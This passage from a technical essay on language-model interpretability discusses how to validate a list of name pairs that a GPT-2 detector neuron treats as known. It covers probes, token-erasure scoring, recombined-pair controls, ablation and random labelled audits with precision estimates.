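Repeating the whole process might help identify unstable entries, because those that appear in several runs are less likely to be one-off inventions. However, a model can also invent the same thing repeatedly. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025), which studies how reproducible such lists are, notes that Hu and colleagues ran the process once, in English, from a single starting name.

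### Looking at later layers

In a larger model such as Gemma 2, a researcher could check early detections against known-entity features in the middle layers. For GPT-2, the researcher would have to train a sparse autoencoder or a linear probe on pairs that the model clearly does or doesn't know. The test would catch errors that the model corrects after the first layer. It would miss any error that later layers copy from the first, and it would reject some known pairs if the later features respond only to names with stored facts.

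*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives some guidance on which layers to use. Busigin and Pinter split ordinary words into artificial pieces, such as "po" and "or", and measured how closely a model's state at the last piece came to match its state for the whole word. Models with rotary position encoding mostly completed this process within one to five layers. Models that learn a separate code for each position, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten. A test in GPT-2's second layer might therefore be too early.

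Busigin and Pinter also trained a linear probe to predict whether the model would assemble a word successfully. In Llama 2 7B, its AUROC was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had discarded the middle 60% of cases to separate success from failure more clearly. All the inputs were real words that the model can read as a single token, so the probe was never tested on unknown words, and the study left out most names. Even an AUROC of 0.97 for known and unknown pairs would not be enough to produce a full list, because under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a cut-off that accepted one unknown pair in 10,000 would find about 14% of the known ones.

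Kaplan and colleagues' classifier did have to reject invented words, and its errors resemble those of the GPT-2 detector. It accepted "quadruropic" and "nonwith", which consist of familiar pieces, and rejected "Unitarianism". The nonwords it accepted generally looked like real words, and the real words it rejected were often rare or complex. Combining pieces over many layers helps, but a new combination of familiar pieces can still be mistaken for a real word.

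They also tested whether a single state contains the whole word. They inserted the state from a word's last token into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote all the word's pieces. This failed at every layer for 22.6% of multi-token words. A filter based on this method would therefore miss more than a fifth of such words, in addition to any nonwords it wrongly accepted.

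In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) inferred a model's vocabulary from the information its states lose. They trained probes to identify a token and its neighbours from the state at one position. At most positions, the probes still worked after several layers, but at the last token of a known name, information about the separate tokens quickly disappeared. This suggests that the model had replaced the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name.

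The researchers used this to score any stretch of text. They measured how much the probes' probability for the correct tokens fell between layer 1 and layer 9, added the falls for tokens inside the stretch, and subtracted those for tokens just outside it. A complete name should score higher than part of one, because when the stretch covers only part of a name, some of the lost information concerns tokens outside it.

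This method extracted about 1,800 sequences from 500 Wikipedia articles for Llama 2 7B, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or named entities. On another collection of text, the share was 29.7%. For Llama 3 8B, the shares on the two collections were only 5% and 3%. The method also missed nearly all the multi-token words and names in the articles.

The low precision for Llama 3 partly reflects how Feucht and colleagues counted errors. They counted "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding" as errors because neither is a single word or a named entity, but a model could well have learned them as units. They acknowledge that there is no authoritative list to compare with. They also leave open how their score behaves on plausible but fictional names, which researchers would need to know to study recombined pairs.

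### Recombined pairs as controls

The tests so far judge individual entries, and recombined pairs show how often those tests are wrong. Researchers make these pairs by swapping the parts of known pairs and removing any result that is also known or that occurs in the corpus. Every word then appears in both a known and an unknown pair, so recognising likely first or second words isn't enough to tell the two groups apart. The tokens in the two groups should also be equally common in text, since head 7 favours rare tokens.

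Measuring very low error rates takes many controls. If a test makes no errors on n controls, its true error rate is probably below 3/n. The 90% precision target requires an error rate below 4 in a million, and showing this would take about 750,000 controls with no errors. This is feasible for an automatic test because 1,000 first names and 1,000 surnames give a million combinations.

Most unknown pairs are easier to reject than recombined pairs, so the error rate on recombined pairs doesn't apply to them. Suppose that 5,000 likely first halves and 20,000 likely second halves give 100 million recombined pairs, and that there are 2.4 billion other pairs. If the detector accepts 0.1% of the recombined pairs and one in a million of the others, it would make about 100,000 errors on recombined pairs and 2,400 on the rest. Recombined pairs would be 4% of the candidates but about 98% of the false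 entries. Testing the detector on random word pairs would therefore miss almost all of these errors.

Controls made by swapping the parts of known pairs can miss errors too. They won't include an entry like "electrical flowers" unless both words are in the starting set, so researchers also need some random pairs.

### Removing the detector and weighing its effects

Resetting neuron 0.2946 to its usual level for unknown pairs could also identify individual false entries. For example, a middle-layer probe might classify both "Hong Kong" and "Marshall Kong" as known before the reset, but only "Hong Kong" afterward. This would show that the false positive for "Marshall Kong" depended on the neuron, while other signals were enough for the probe to recognize "Hong Kong".

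The test works only if the later signal is reliable, and it misses errors that several neurons share or that later layers have already corrected. Removal can also have side effects. When Balogh removed GPT-2 heads that detect repeated tokens, the model also processed non-repeated tokens differently. Resetting the neuron on known pairs would show how large these side effects are. If the probe then rejected known pairs too, its rejection of "Marshall Kong" would not be evidence that the entry is false.

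A more systematic approach is to weight connections by their effect on real text. In their study for the Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Wu and Batson sorted the direct connections from "IN" by effectiveness (how much each one changes the predictions) instead of size. The useless connection to "utions" dropped far down the list, and the connection to "E" rose to second place.

The ranking works less well elsewhere. For a feature that responds to the ends of words in French and other European languages, the more effective connections still included both harmful and helpful ones. There was also no gap between effective and ineffective connections from "IN", so any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary. Estimating effectiveness takes a great deal of text, and measuring whether a connection helps or harms is even more demanding when it doesn't lead directly to the output, as with head 7's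 matches.

On the GPT-2 list, the method would give an effectiveness of zero to any pair that never occurs in the text. It would reject "Marshall Kong" for the same reason a corpus count would, so agreement between the two tests is weak confirmation. It would also give many rare but real names a low score.

### Adding a second test

In the opening example, the detector produces 90,000 real entries and 252,600 false ones. Suppose a second test accepts 90% of the real entries and 1% of the false ones. This leaves 81,000 real entries and about 2,500 false ones, which raises precision from 26% to 97%.

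The result depends on the second test accepting only 1% of the false entries already on the list. The first test wrongly accepted these pairs, so they may be unusually difficult. If the second test shares half of the first test's errors, about 126,300 false entries remain, and precision rises only to 39%.

Two tests can wrongly accept many of the same pairs even when the correlation between their errors is low. If the second test wrongly accepts 1% of all unknown pairs, including half of those that the first test wrongly accepts, the correlation is only about 0.05, because both tests are right about nearly every pair. Balogh found an average correlation of 0.13 between the false positives of four GPT-2 heads. Only one new token in 600 produced a false positive in all four, but he attributes this mainly to two heads that each rarely make errors.

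It is better to measure the second test's error rate on false entries that passed the first. Another neuron that depends on head 7 will probably do badly on these entries. A corpus count should do well on accidental matches, because a coincidence in head 7's weights doesn't make two words occur together in text.

### A procedure with a random audit

For the GPT-2 detector, the following order would use the cheap tests first:

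1. Decide what counts as known, and whether pieces of longer names count, before looking at the list.
2. Set the detector's threshold with known pairs that played no part in finding it, and measure its false-positive rate on recombined and random pairs.
3. Run every listed pair through GPT-2 and drop those that don't activate the neuron. This removes entries that passed only because the filter assumed full attention to the first word.
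4. Count the remaining pairs in OpenWebText, both next to each other and within five tokens. Keep those that occur clearly more often than chance, and mark the ones that pass only with a gap.
5. Use the model's prediction of the second word to decide borderline cases.
6. Draw 200 random entries from the final list, mix them with known and recombined controls, and ask two people to label them without seeing any scores.
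7. Label a random sample of the rejected entries too.

The sample in step 6 has to come from the whole list. The original GPT-2 list groups entries by their second word, so its first page isn't representative. The labellers should look up each entry, and they need separate labels for complete names, pieces of names, entries with no source, and entries they can't decide on. Researchers can then report the precision with and without the pieces of names.

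For a sample of n entries and a precision of p, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a sample of 200 entries and a precision of 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. Narrowing it to 3 points would take about 1,070 entries. For a list as short as the published ones, labeling every entry is easier.

The margin covers only sampling error, but labellers also make mistakes. If they reject 10% of the real entries among the controls and accept 5% of the false ones, a list with a true precision of 50% would appear to have a precision of 47.5%. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting 5 points from the apparent precision and dividing by 0.85, which also widens the margin to about 8 points.

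Cleaning the list also removes real entries. In the example with two independent tests, the detector misses 10,000 of the 100,000 known pairs and the second test removes another 9,000, leaving 81,000 in the final list. Rare names are more likely to be missing, because tests based on corpus counts, predictions and later layers all tend to reject them. A cleaned list will therefore make the model's knowledge look more concentrated on famous people and common phrases than it is.

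The audit of rejected entries gives only a rough estimate of this loss. In the example, the second test rejects about 259,000 entries, of which 3.5% are real. A sample of 200 would contain about seven real entries, which is consistent with a total loss of about 4,000 to 18,000. Labelling more of the entries that only just failed would improve the estimate, provided the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

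Further tests soon stop being worthwhile. A third test that also accepted 90% of real entries would wrongly remove 8,100 of them, and it would remove at most about 2,500 false ones.
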